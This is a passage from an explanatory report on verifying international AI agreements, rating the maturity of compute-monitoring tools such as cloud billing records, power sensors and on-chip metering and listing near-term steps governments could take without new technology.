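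- **Requires R&D:** the idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- **Speculative:** there is no clear way to build it.

Cloud companies' billing records could be used now, because the companies already collect them. Each company's records cover only its own services, and none cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself. Identity checks on cloud customers are possible in the near term and need little new technology. But the companies would have to share information, because a customer turned away by one could split the work among several others.

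Some mechanisms get two ratings. Electricity meters can already detect large amounts of computing, but Ansari rates their use for identifying AI training as near-term. Programs that recognize training from a cluster's activity have reached 95 percent accuracy. They are rated deployable where the operator cooperates, but near-term where the operator is trying to deceive them. In April, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and others have since begun to report them, but only from experiments on single chips and simulations.

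Several of the mechanisms a treaty would depend on most still require R&D, including chips that securely count their own operations. Ansari concludes that the tools treaties most need are the least mature, and that proposals such as the pause button assume technology that does not yet exist in a secure enough form. Waiting for chips with these features could also make it harder to put the features into every chip, because chipmaking may have spread to more countries by the time they are in wide use.

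Ansari does relax one requirement. A treaty's equipment would not have to withstand every attack, as long as it revealed tampering. The IAEA's seals work this way. A state that breaks a seal exposes its violation, and the other parties can respond.

The five-year forecast for data centers by Harack and colleagues differs less from Ansari's study than its more hopeful tone suggests. Harack and colleagues rate whole agreements, in which inspectors and devices outside the chip can partly replace the features that Ansari finds immature. Their forecast also depends on an effort that has barely started. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing involve only racks of chips, and none has yet covered a full-size data center whose owner was trying to cheat.

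### Steps that need no new technology

Governments could take several steps with what they already have:

- Agree on what counts as an AI incident, who must report it and how quickly, then test the channel with exercises.
- Exchange lists of their largest data centers, which satellites can check.
- Record new AI chips as they leave the factory, and collect sales records for older ones.
- Give notice of very large training runs, and compare the notices with cloud companies' bills.
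- Protect whistleblowers, and let outside auditors into AI companies.

Scher and colleagues begin a possible path to their treaty with similar steps. The two countries would first make limited declarations about their hardware. Then they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs. The reports would include data center locations but not weights or algorithms. The countries would negotiate a ban only after that, while testing ways to verify how chips are used. This order makes sense even for governments that never want a ban, because a list of data centers and a working incident channel are useful under almost any agreement.

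The early steps would provide only modest assurance, because a state could leave a military site off its list or give notice of only nine runs out of ten. The dialogue that began in September would be a natural place to exchange the first lists. The Institute for Progress suggests also using it to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept, and whether the two countries should audit each other or leave that to a third party.

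The next steps are network taps, power sensors that work across thousands of chips, and neutral data centers, which need engineering and testing but probably no scientific breakthrough. A limit on training that allows ordinary work to continue would depend on them. Without them, governments that wanted a limit soon would have to rely on many more inspectors or, as the draft treaty provides, switch off any chips whose use they could not verify.

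Governments can pay for prototypes now, even though trustworthy metering inside chips and fast cryptographic proofs for large models still need research. The Institute for Progress cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small data center secure enough to protect valuable model weights from foreign spies, which is about the price of 1,200 to 1,700 H100s. Engineers could use one to find out how much of the security that a neutral data center needs is already achievable.
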